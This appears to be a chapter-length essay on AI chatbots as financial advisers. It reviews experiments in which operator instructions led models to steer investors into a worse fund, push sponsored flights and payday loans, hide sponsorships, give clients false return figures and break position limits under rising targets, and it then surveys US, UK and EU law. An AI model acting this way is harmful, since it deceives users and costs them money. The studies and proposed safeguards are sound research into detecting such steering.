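x < [β_B(1 − α_B) − β_A(1 − α_A)] / (α_A − α_B)

Suppose fund A charges 1 per purchase and 2% at the end, while fund B charges 2 per purchase and 1% at the end. The threshold is (2 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.98) / 0.01 = 100. The table shows what remains of each payment after both fees, before multiplying by M.

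| Paid in each period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 × 0.98 = 48.02 | 48 × 0.99 = 47.52 | A |
| 100 | 99 × 0.98 = 97.02 | 98 × 0.99 = 97.02 | equal |
| 200 | 199 × 0.98 = 195.02 | 198 × 0.99 = 196.02 | B |

A saver who pays in 50 and picks fund B ends up about 1% behind whether the market booms or crashes, so the choice is a loss at any level of risk aversion (γ).

The experiment used higher fees. Fund A charged a fixed 2 plus 9% of the amount invested, and fund B charged a fixed 6 plus 3%, so fund B was cheaper for anyone who invested more than 66.7 of their income of 100 per period. Participants chose how much to invest before they saw the exact fees, so the advice couldn't affect which fund was better for them.

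Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. When fund B was better, 88% chose correctly, but only 28% did when fund A was better. Many people probably just picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which resembles the annual charge that investors often compare.

### What the instruction did

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. For each investor, the researchers picked one of the two funds at random and instructed the chatbot to promote it. The chatbot had the fees and the amount the person was investing, but the researchers gave it no arguments to use. Investors could send up to ten messages, though the most common number was one.

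Other investors got advice from a human, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund assigned to that adviser. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
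| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If the drop held for a million bank customers, one line of instructions would move 293,000 of them into the worse fund.

The bias came from the instruction. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better for each of 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, it was right 99% of the time. It still argued for the wrong fund when instructed to, even though it could evidently do the sum.

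Bad advice also misled people who would have chosen well without it. Among those for whom fund B was better, the share choosing correctly fell from 88% to 48%. This group had higher financial literacy on average, and Greubel and colleagues question whether that is enough protection. The evidence for their doubt is a little weaker than it looks, because some of the group may have been right only because they chose the lower percentage fee, and they would have had no good reason to resist an argument for the other fund.

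The stakes were also tiny. Given the odds the researchers set for the index, choosing the worse fund never cost an investor more than about 9 pence on average. People may check more carefully when choosing a pension. But an investor who paid in the full 100 each period and chose the worse fund ended up 2.2% behind, which would be $2,200 on a pot of $100,000.

The human advisers also moved people in both directions, but less. For lay advisers, the gap between promoting the better and the worse fund was 31 points, compared with 53 to 55 for the chatbots. The comparison with professionals is less clear because it included only 200 investors. When promoting the worse fund, the professionals moved investors toward it about as much as the chatbots did, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

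It is uncertain why the chatbot was more persuasive. It mentioned the fees in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for the humans, but differences in the type of argument didn't explain its success. GPT-5 mini also rated the transcripts for persuasiveness, without knowing who had written them, and gave the chatbot an average of 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. These scores accounted for much of the gap in success. A model may favour its own writing, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Some of the humans may also have decided not to push a bad fund for a £2.50 commission.

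### When the operator only hints

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and travel and shopping companies already run chatbots that recommend products. These chatbots' instructions can be less blunt than those in the fund experiment. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested milder instructions on 23 models from seven families. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant and was encouraged, but not required, to favour certain sponsoring airlines. It then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

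Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. If the flights are otherwise equivalent, the sponsored one is a worse choice for the user because it costs more.

On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The operator's profit had a less consistent effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. The model seems to have followed the hint whenever the customer could afford the fare, largely regardless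 of the size of the commission. Rich customers can more easily afford the extra cost, but they still get no benefit from paying it.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because they depend on which model marks the replies. Maier and colleagues also tested ten newer open models and had three different models mark the same replies. The share counted as recommending the sponsored flight ranged from 47% to 71%.

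Wu and colleagues also tested a case closer to financial advice, in which a user in serious money trouble asked for help. The instructions encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them at most 1% of the time, while every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time, including GPT-5.1 at 71%. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o named a payday lender or loan in all 200 replies, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

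A payday loan might be the least bad choice for a tenant who faces eviction on Friday and has no other credit. But a model that suggests one to nearly everybody in financial trouble can't be distinguishing that tenant from people who could negotiate with their creditors instead.

Instructing models to serve only the customer made most of them recommend the expensive flight less often. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Newer versions may not do this, but a company that writes "put the customer first" in its instructions to a chatbot should check how that affects the chatbot's recommendations.

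### Disclosure as a remedy

The obvious remedy is to tell customers about the conflict of interest, as financial law already requires in some cases. The fund experiment tested this disclosure with a chatbot presented as the bank's. Another participant played the bank, and investors knew that their choice of fund would affect that person's bonus.

The disclosure made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of investors choosing the better one was only 0.8 points higher with the disclosure than without it. The margin of error runs from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher, so the disclosure may have given some protection, but not nearly enough to undo a 29-point drop.

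However, the disclosure didn't include the size of the bonus or which fund would trigger it. Someone who knows only that the bank has an interest can't tell whether to follow the advice or do the opposite. If everyone had ignored the advice, those who received good advice would have lost out. The bank's name may also have made the chatbot seem more trustworthy, which could have hidden some of the disclosure's effect.

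A more specific label did little better in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In this study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books on offer counted as sponsored. Some people used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

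| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The warning and labels showed customers which books the chatbot was promoting, but lowered the share who picked a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Even a reduction of 12 points, about the largest consistent with the data, would have left nearly half of the customers with a sponsored book.

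Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label identified the product without making people see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. The transcripts give this some support. The chatbots attached more caveats to the unsponsored books and described them more briefly, and these were the two strongest predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book. A label on the sponsored book doesn't supply the information the chatbot left out about the others.

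This experiment doesn't show that the customers lost anything. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average, and people who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1. The fund experiment shows a clear loss but used a vaguer disclosure. Neither study tested a label that named the promoted fund when that fund was the worse one. Such a label might work better, because investors would have a specific mistake to look for.

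Operators also can't rely on the model to disclose sponsorship. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the customer asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the most protective of customers in the other tests, failed to disclose it at least 95% of the time. If the operator's software added a label automatically, the disclosure would at least appear every time.

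Customers can partly protect themselves by giving the chatbot more specific instructions. Maier and colleagues added a request to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but they had also told the models to choose by price. When they told the models to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and not to discuss sponsorship, without asking for a table, the open models' rate fell to 2.4%, so the table may not be the main reason for the improvement.

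The cheapest flight is easy to identify, but a saver comparing two funds that each charge two fees may not know which is cheapest. The saver would do better to ask how much money would be left in each fund after a given number of payments. Nobody in these studies tried asking that. A table of the answers would still be limited to the products that the operator lets the chatbot see.

Herweg draws a broader conclusion in the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026): "Simply being transparent about the use of AI is therefore not enough." He, Greubel and Guhling propose screening for dominated recommendations. If two available products offer the same benefits but one always leaves the client with less, the firm shouldn't recommend that one unless it records a reason specific to the client. In the worked example, the bank's software would compare the client's payment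 with the threshold of 100 before sending the answer.

Such a screen protects clients who don't notice bad advice. There may be many of them, so a bank that waits for complaints could take a long time to discover a problem. Investors whom the neutral chatbot had steered toward the worse fund rated its advice 3.75 out of 5, only slightly below the 4.08 from those it had steered toward the better one.

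### When nobody asks for harm

An operator may get harmful behaviour from a model just by setting it a target, without ever mentioning a bad product. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested this with EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which a model does an economic job, such as managing a portfolio or setting wages, under a rule that protects someone. The model acts through software tools, so the researchers could usually check for violations by looking at the trade it placed or the wage it set. In most cases the model acts on its own, so it isn't strictly an AI adviser, but some cases involve advising clients.

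The eight models broke the rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of the cases in which they took action. GLM-5 had the lowest rate, followed by GPT-5.4 at 10.7%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had the highest.

Ling and colleagues wrote different versions of the same situations. In one, the model had only a performance target. In another, the user asked it outright to break the rule. In a third, somebody else, such as a manager, pressured it. For three of the rules, the table gives the lowest and highest violation rates among the eight models in the first two versions.

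| Rule | Model has only a target | User asks for the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a risky holding within its limit | 2–94% | 0% |
| Don't give clients false figures | 31–71% | 0–12% |
| Pay at least the minimum wage | 0–25% | 44–100% |

The position limit caps how much of a portfolio can go into a single risky asset, for example at 20%. If that asset falls by half, a portfolio at the limit loses 10%, while one with 40% in the asset loses 20%. When they had only a return target to meet, GPT-5.4 mini broke the limit in 92% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. Yet none of the eight models broke it when the user asked them to. Perhaps the target distracted the models from the rule, and the user's request drew their attention to it.

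The second row is the most relevant to advice. In one of these cases, a client mentions that a competitor has quoted a higher return, and the model must either give its own product's true past return or match the competitor's figure. Even GLM-5, the safest model overall, gave false figures in 62% of the cases where it had only a target, and GPT-5.4 did so in 52%.

In the minimum wage cases, by contrast, the models committed far more violations when the user asked for them. Across the whole collection, six of the eight models broke rules more often on request than when they had only a target. Still, an evaluator who tested only requests to break rules would have given every model a perfect score on the position limit. The individual percentages are rough because each combination of job, rule and source of pressure averages only about 16 cases.

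Targets didn't always cause harm, either. When a firm was behind on its target for money under management and riskier products counted double towards it, seven of the eight models never recommended a product too risky for the client. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 19% of the time.

The pressure was stronger when the return target kept rising. Ling and colleagues had eight models manage portfolios for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. All eight obeyed the position limit for the first ten periods. Then the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and seven of the eight broke the limit in at least 90% of their decisions over the next ten. GPT-5.4 broke it every time, although it had done so in only 2% of the one-off cases. In matched runs where the target stayed at its first level, no model broke the limit.

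This was a harsh test, because the only options were to miss the target or break the rule. But managers do set targets that can't be met honestly. A bank that raised its chatbot's sales target every quarter might see no violations for a year and then many at once.

### What a test of the model misses

An evaluator who tested GPT-5 mini on the two funds would have found it right 99% of the time and might well have declared it immune to bias on this task. With one added instruction, the same model left about two thirds of investors in the worse fund. A test of the model alone doesn't cover the operator's instructions, the targets it sets or the list of products it allows the chatbot to recommend. The operator can change all of these the day after the test without changing the model's name or version.

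Testing can still measure how well a model resists harmful instructions. An evaluator can write such instructions and count how often the model follows them, as Wu and colleagues did with payday loans. The difference between Claude 4.5 Opus and the other models shows that developers can build in some resistance. However, an operator that wants to sell payday loans can choose a model that follows these instructions more often.

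The finished product therefore needs its own test, and an outsider can use the dominance rule to test it without seeing the instructions. Suppose a bank offers the two funds from the worked example. The tester poses as two savers who are alike except that one pays in 50 a month and the other 200, and asks each question many times to average out random variation in the answers. An unbiased chatbot recommends fund A to the first saver and fund B to the second, while a chatbot instructed to promote B tends to recommend it to both.

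This test wouldn't catch a bank that steers clients towards riskier funds with higher charges, because a riskier fund may do better in some outcomes and so isn't dominated. It also wouldn't catch a bank that leaves the cheapest fund off its list. The tester would have to compare the bank's products with the rest of the market, or get permission to read the chatbot's instructions, to find those biases.

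## What financial-advice law asks of a chatbot

An outside tester usually can't read a bank's instructions to its chatbot, but a financial regulator can demand them. Whether a regulator has such power over a chatbot depends mainly on whether the chatbot's answers count as regulated advice, which the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union define differently.

Financial-advice law has few rules about which portfolios are acceptable, because the same portfolio can suit one client and not another. It mostly requires advisers to find out enough about the client and to have good reason to think the recommendation fits, which is close to the missing-facts test. Suppose a chatbot tells a 63-year-old woman to put all of her $300,000 in savings into stocks. She plans to retire in two years and will have little income besides Social Security. If stocks then fall by 30%, she loses $90,000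 just before she needs to start spending. The same advice could suit another 63-year-old who has a risk aversion (γ) of 3, $50,000 saved and a pension worth $300,000 today, since the life-cycle formula would put all of that client's savings into stocks.

### The United States

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others about securities, such as stocks and bonds, for compensation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, interprets this definition broadly. Its staff said in 1987 that advice can count even if it names no particular security, so telling someone to "put it all into stocks" could qualify.

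An adviser under the Act is a fiduciary, so it must put the client's interests ahead of its own. The SEC's 2019 interpretation divides this obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Under the duty of care, the adviser must reasonably inquire into the client's finances, experience and goals, and reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest. Under the duty of loyalty, it must remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Disclosure looks like a weak safeguard for chatbots, because it did little to reduce steering in the fund experiment.

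Brokers, who carry out trades for customers, follow a separate SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020. A broker who recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in that customer's best interest. The rule lists relevant facts about the customer, including age, other investments, tax status, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. If a broker's chatbot relied almost entirely on the customer's stated risk tolerance, the broker would struggle to show that it had considered the other facts.

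Retirement accounts have a further layer of law, and it has just become thinner. In 2024 the Labor Department widened its definition of a fiduciary, and in March 2026 two federal courts in Texas threw the new rule out, as the US Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* page records. The department went back to a test from 1975 and said it would not write a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). Under the old test, someone paid for retirement advice is a fiduciary only if all five of these conditions hold:

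1. The advice concerns the value of investments or whether to buy or sell them.
2. The adviser gives it regularly.
3. Both sides have an agreement or understanding about it.
4. They understand that it will be a primary basis for investment decisions.
5. It fits the particular needs of the plan or saver.

The 2024 rule would have covered one-off advice to move money out of a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. Under the 1975 test, a single conversation fails the second condition. If the 63-year-old consulted a chatbot every month, its advice might meet that condition, but a notice telling her not to rely on the answers would make the fourth harder to meet. Human advisers can fall outside the test for the same reasons. But Regulation Best Interest and state best-interest standards still apply, according to InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule,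 handing win to industry groups* (2026), so a broker who recommends the move still has duties to the customer.

It is unclear whether a general chatbot falls under the Advisers Act. Its developer charges subscription fees, and the chatbot regularly answers questions about securities. But the Act exempts publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to investment newsletters that gave all their readers the same impersonal advice. OpenAI would find it difficult to claim the exemption for the finance feature it launched in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the feature can read a user's balances, investments and debts from linked accounts and remember their goals. OpenAI could reply that it sells a general tool and has never presented itself as an investment adviser. In IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI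 Can Give Financial Advice*, Sebastian Benthall of New York University's law school calls the question of responsibility "really unresolved". According to the same article, the chatbot companies owe readers nothing in law, but the wording of the Act doesn't support so definite a claim.

### The United Kingdom

British firms need authorisation from the FCA to advise on investments. The legal definition covers advice about a particular investment, such as "put everything into this tracker fund", but normally excludes generic advice, such as "put everything into stocks". A chat can easily move from generic advice to regulated advice, because the user's obvious next question is which fund to buy.

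An authorised adviser must then check suitability. It has to learn about the client's knowledge, experience, finances and objectives, including risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. For the 63-year-old, ability to bear losses would probably rule out an all-stock portfolio, however much risk she said she would accept.

Few British consumers get such advice, so since April 2026 authorised firms have been able to offer a lighter service called targeted support. A firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics, such as people near retirement whose pensions are all in cash, and makes a suggestion designed for that group. A bank's chatbot that tailored its answer to each customer would go beyond this permission and have to meet the full suitability rules. Regulated firms told the Mills Review, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, that they can't offer the personal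 help that unregulated chatbots already give. The review suggests loosening the limits later if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer mistakes.

The FCA currently treats general chatbots as outside its remit but says that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In an October speech, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, asked the developers of general chatbots for clear and consistent disclaimers but set no deadline. Such disclaimers would help many users. In the FCA's July survey of young investors, 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In its April survey, only 40% of consumers correctly said that there is no formal route to compensation after bad investment advice from a general chatbot.

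Fatchett (2026), a solicitor, says in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's reading deserves serious scrutiny, but also sees "genuine legal complications". The legislation gives this challenge some support. For most authorised firms, regulated advice means a personal recommendation, but for unauthorised companies it covers any advice on the merits of buying a particular investment, personal or not. A general chatbot that recommends a named fund seems to fit this wider definition, unless its developer can show that it isn't advising "by way of business".

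The Mills Review recommended that the FCA examine this question, along with the risk of harm to consumers, within three to six months, which means by early January 2027. It left open whether the result should be new guidance, a request to the government for new law, or no change. But Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that it would not push for legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

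### The European Union

The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, defines investment advice much as Britain does, because the British rules grew out of it. Advice is a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments, so a general chatbot that names a fund for a particular saver could be giving it, while one that discusses stocks in general would not be. The suitability check is also nearly the same as Britain's, and covers the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, objectives and risk tolerance. Under the detailed rules, using an automated system doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility for this check.

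The EU also regulates AI directly through the AI Act, which puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not AI that gives investment advice. Under the Act, a bank's chatbot mainly has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

Credit scores are usually singled out because a bad one can shut a person out of housing or other essentials, whereas someone who gets bad investment advice can ignore it. But investment advice can put more money at risk. A model that moves the 63-year-old's $300,000 into stocks doesn't count as high-risk, even though one that helps a bank refuse a $10,000 loan does. The evidence that people often follow a chatbot toward the worse of two funds also suggests that having the final say may not protect users much.

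The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

### Knowledge without consequences

*Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?*, a 2024 paper by Andrew Lo and Ross, sets out four problems for language models that give financial advice: having expertise in the subject, tailoring it to the user, earning trust by respecting the user's ethical standards, and complying with regulation. By 2026 Lo considered the first largely solved. Lo told CNBC that models already have enough financial knowledge to replace human advisers but have no fiduciary duty, because they can't suffer for their mistakes as a human adviser can. Without such consequences, the principle of putting the client first "has no teeth". Lo told MIT Sloan that if ChatGPT gives bad advice or a model trades ahead of its user,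 "they will not go to prison".

A model can't go to prison, but a company that relies on one can still be held responsible for its errors, just as a bank is when it relies on a faulty spreadsheet. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about a refund, and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it follows the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what it tells customers. Lo's argument is therefore strongest for general chatbots, where it is uncertain whether any company has the duty.

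Consequences are also an imperfect remedy for bias because they depend on someone noticing the harm, and a single user can't detect a bias of a few points. The planners in Hong Kong gave women worse advice even though they could have lost clients or licences for it.

Lo wants to build a model that would be a true fiduciary. According to Woods, Lo plans to train it on American laws, regulations and court cases about financial ethics, a "fossil record" of the ways people have cheated investors, and to release it free. This might well produce a more loyal adviser. But by Lo's own argument, AI advisers lack consequences, which more knowledge would not supply. It is also unclear who would compensate a client harmed by a free model.

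### Who answers to the 63-year-old

Suppose that the chatbot went on to name a stock fund, so that its answer counts as advice in Europe too.

| | A bank's chatbot | A general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The bank's brokerage or advisory arm | Unsettled |
| United Kingdom | The bank | Nobody under financial rules, on the FCA's view |
| European Union | The bank | Possibly the developer, if the answer was a personal recommendation |

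The bank remains responsible even if another company built the model. In Britain the customer could sue over a breach of the suitability rules, or complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order the bank to pay compensation. If the chatbot had said only "put everything into stocks", she would have a weaker case. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, would probably still apply, but customers can't sue for a breach of it.

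American law gives a client who loses money on bad advice fewer remedies than the word "fiduciary" suggests. Regulation Best Interest gives customers no new right to sue. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that, under the Advisers Act, a client can cancel the contract and recover fees but can't claim damages for the loss. The client would more likely take the firm to arbitration or rely on state law, and the SEC could punish the firm separately.

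If she brought a claim against the developer of a general chatbot, her first obstacle would be the terms of use. Under OpenAI's terms for American users at the end of 2025, users should not treat answers as a substitute for professional advice, and the company's liability is limited to the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the previous twelve months. For a $20 monthly subscription, the limit would be $240, while her loss was $90,000. Anthropic's consumer terms from the same period go further and forbid users to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities or to get advice about them, because the company isn't a registered adviser.

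Such terms are hard to reconcile with how people use the products and, in OpenAI's case, with how the company advertises them. OpenAI says that its finance feature is "not a replacement for professional financial advice", but also that it helps users plan for big decisions. The company reports that more than 50 finance professionals helped evaluate the feature, and that the default model scored 79 out of 100 on OpenAI's own benchmark. OpenAI also plans to let users apply for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT. If partners pay for such referrals, it will be harder to describe the service as mere information. The Mills Review lists referral fees and paid placement among the factors that could bring unregulated services closer to regulated activity.

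A disclaimer doesn't settle the matter in any of the three places, because regulators consider what a service does as well as how it is labelled. British and EU consumer law can also invalidate unfair terms. But a user who lost money would still need a legal basis for her claim. The EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, won't provide one because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not investment losses.

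### Testing before release

None of these laws requires a chatbot to pass a test for economically harmful bias before it advises anyone, though some require or encourage other kinds of testing.

In the United States, SEC staff suggested in 2017 that robo-advisers, which invest customers' money using fixed algorithms, should test their code before use and periodically afterwards. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required brokers and advisers to test their technology for conflicts of interest before using it with investors. Such a test might have caught a chatbot instructed to promote the bank's more expensive fund, but it would have missed one that recommended 40% in stocks to everyone, because that involves no conflict of interest. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

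British firms must monitor whether some customer groups get worse outcomes than others, which could reveal a gender gap once a chatbot is in use. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice that include testing results across customer groups, but according to EconoTimes, the examples add no new requirements.

The FCA's own early tests of language models had a narrower purpose. In *Money talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain 241 financial and economic terms as if to an eight-year-old, and instructed the models never to give advice. GPT-4 lowered the reading age from 14–16 to nine or ten, and FCA staff rated most of the models' definitions as accurate. Some were misleading, such as one implying that the money from a debit card is magic. Several reviewers found it difficult to score even these short definitions consistently, and scoring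 advice for bias would be harder.

EU guidance comes closest to requiring a test before release. In its guidelines on suitability, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects firms that automate advice to have a written testing plan, keep the results and suspend the service if they find an error that could lead to unsuitable advice. Firms choose their own tests, so a bank could, but need not, use feature concentration to check that its chatbot bases its advice on more than the risk answer.

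The AI Act is stricter about credit scoring, which it classes as high-risk. Developers must test a high-risk system against measures set in advance before they sell it, and examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Even if lawmakers added investment advice to the high-risk list, developers would be examining their data for problems like the lower share of stocks recommended to women. A chatbot that gave every 63-year-old client the same unsuitable portfolio could pass that examination, because it would not discriminate among them.

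## Must an adviser be free of bias, or only better than the alternatives?

Ross, Kim and Lo's demand for immunity goes further than American, British or EU law, but they didn't spell out the argument for it. The best case has four premises:

1. Users can't easily check the advice.
2. Losses from bad advice often take years to appear.
3. One model's tilt reaches millions of people at once.
4. People follow advice that sounds fluent and confident.

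If all four are true, a harmful bias can affect many people before anyone notices. The people it harms can't protect themselves, so someone else would have to remove it before release.

### Evidence for the premises

The evidence that users can't check advice is fairly direct, though it comes from small studies. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), about 60 people played investors with set preferences. Each discussed four shares with a chatbot running on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, and then ranked the shares. The researchers compared this ranking with an expert's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.31 when the chatbot took account of the investor's preferences and 0.11 when it ignored them. Yet participants' ratings of the two chatbots differed detectably on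 only one of seven questions.

When the chatbot had misunderstood most of the preferences, the average was −0.23, so the conversation seems to have pushed people toward the wrong shares. Participants were also more willing to use an extroverted chatbot than a conscientious one, although they ranked the shares worse after talking to the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26). That comparison had about 30 people, so the difference in rankings could be chance. In the larger fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, investors also rated bad advice almost as highly as good advice.

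The delay before losses appear follows from how much stock prices move. Suppose an AI adviser sets a client's equity share too low by an amount d. With the equity premium of 4 points and the volatility of 18% assumed earlier, this costs the client 0.04d a year on average, but the yearly effect has a standard deviation of 0.18d. The average loss reaches twice its standard error after n years, where

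n = (2 × 0.18d / 0.04d)² = 81

The d cancels out, so a client who looked only at their own returns would need about 81 years to detect a tilt, whatever its size. Other mistakes appear sooner, but often too late to undo. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* describes a hypothetical 63-year-old retiree whose chatbot tells her to claim Social Security now. The chatbot may have ignored that her spouse is younger and in poor health, which can make that the wrong advice. High fees are an exception, because a client who checks can find them on the first statement.

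A single model can reach millions of clients, but that alone doesn't show that its bias does more harm than the same bias in human advisers. A client whose equity share is too low loses the same amount whether or not ten million others have the same problem, and ten thousand human advisers with the same habit would do the same total damage. A shared model does make the mistake harder to escape, because a client who asks again gets the same biased advice. It also makes the mistake easier to fix, because a developer can correct one model overnight, far faster than anyone could retrain ten thousand people.

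Whether people follow fluent advice depends on what the adviser is doing. In the fund experiment, a chatbot that promoted the worse fund moved almost 30 in every 100 investors away from the better one. But Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no such effect on a different kind of choice. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Average donations were £26 among people who first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, £28 among those who discussed it with another participant and £30 among those who discussed it with nobody. These differences were not statistically significant, even though people rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human.

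This chatbot was not instructed to push anyone. It affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, and the amounts it suggested averaged £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Advice that mostly agrees with people presumably doesn't change their plans much, even if it is convincing. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for an adviser that argues for one option when the user has no firm view. Ordinary retirement advice falls somewhere between these cases, and Choukhmane and colleagues leave open how far people act on it.

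Even if all four premises hold, they show only that someone other than the user must look for bias, not that the acceptable amount is zero.

### Human advisers' own mistakes

Human advisers have never had to be free of bias, and many are far from it. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) examined the records of more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and almost 500,000 clients from 1999 to 2013. The advisers traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, diversified too little and preferred expensive funds whose managers try to beat the market. After fees, their clients earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they would have from passive investments with similar risks.

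A shortfall of 3% a year leaves a client about 46% behind after twenty years. By comparison, the imaginary AI adviser that told everyone to hold 40% in stocks cost the most cautious of its three clients 0.78% a year.

These advisers invested their own money the same way they invested their clients' money. Their personal funds charged 2.43% a year on average, against 2.36% for their clients' funds, and their own returns were just as poor. They kept investing this way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress. Expensive advice is usually explained by conflicts of interest, since many advisers earn commission on the funds they sell. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many advisers sincerely believed in what they recommended, so a ban on commissions would improve their advice less than policymakers hope.

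The 3% overstates the harm in one respect, because it is measured against a passive portfolio rather than what the clients would have done alone. Some might have left their money in the bank. The fees may also have paid for help that doesn't show up in returns, such as planning.

Conflicts of interest still matter in other settings. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people, posing as clients with different portfolios, to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that served the adviser's interests, such as chasing past returns, while others, such as a portfolio of very cheap index funds, went against those interests. The advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for advisers. They pushed funds with higher fees even on clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified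 portfolio.

Someone who thinks models must be free of bias can reply that human failings don't excuse a machine's. Society tolerates biased human advisers partly because nobody can inspect or repair them. It is reasonable to expect more of a model, because an evaluator can question it thousands of times and its developer can retrain it. But a repair can introduce a new fault. Bakshi and colleagues found that a warning about unreliable risk answers raised the recommended equity share from 4% to 22% for clients unwilling to take any risk.

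### People who have no adviser

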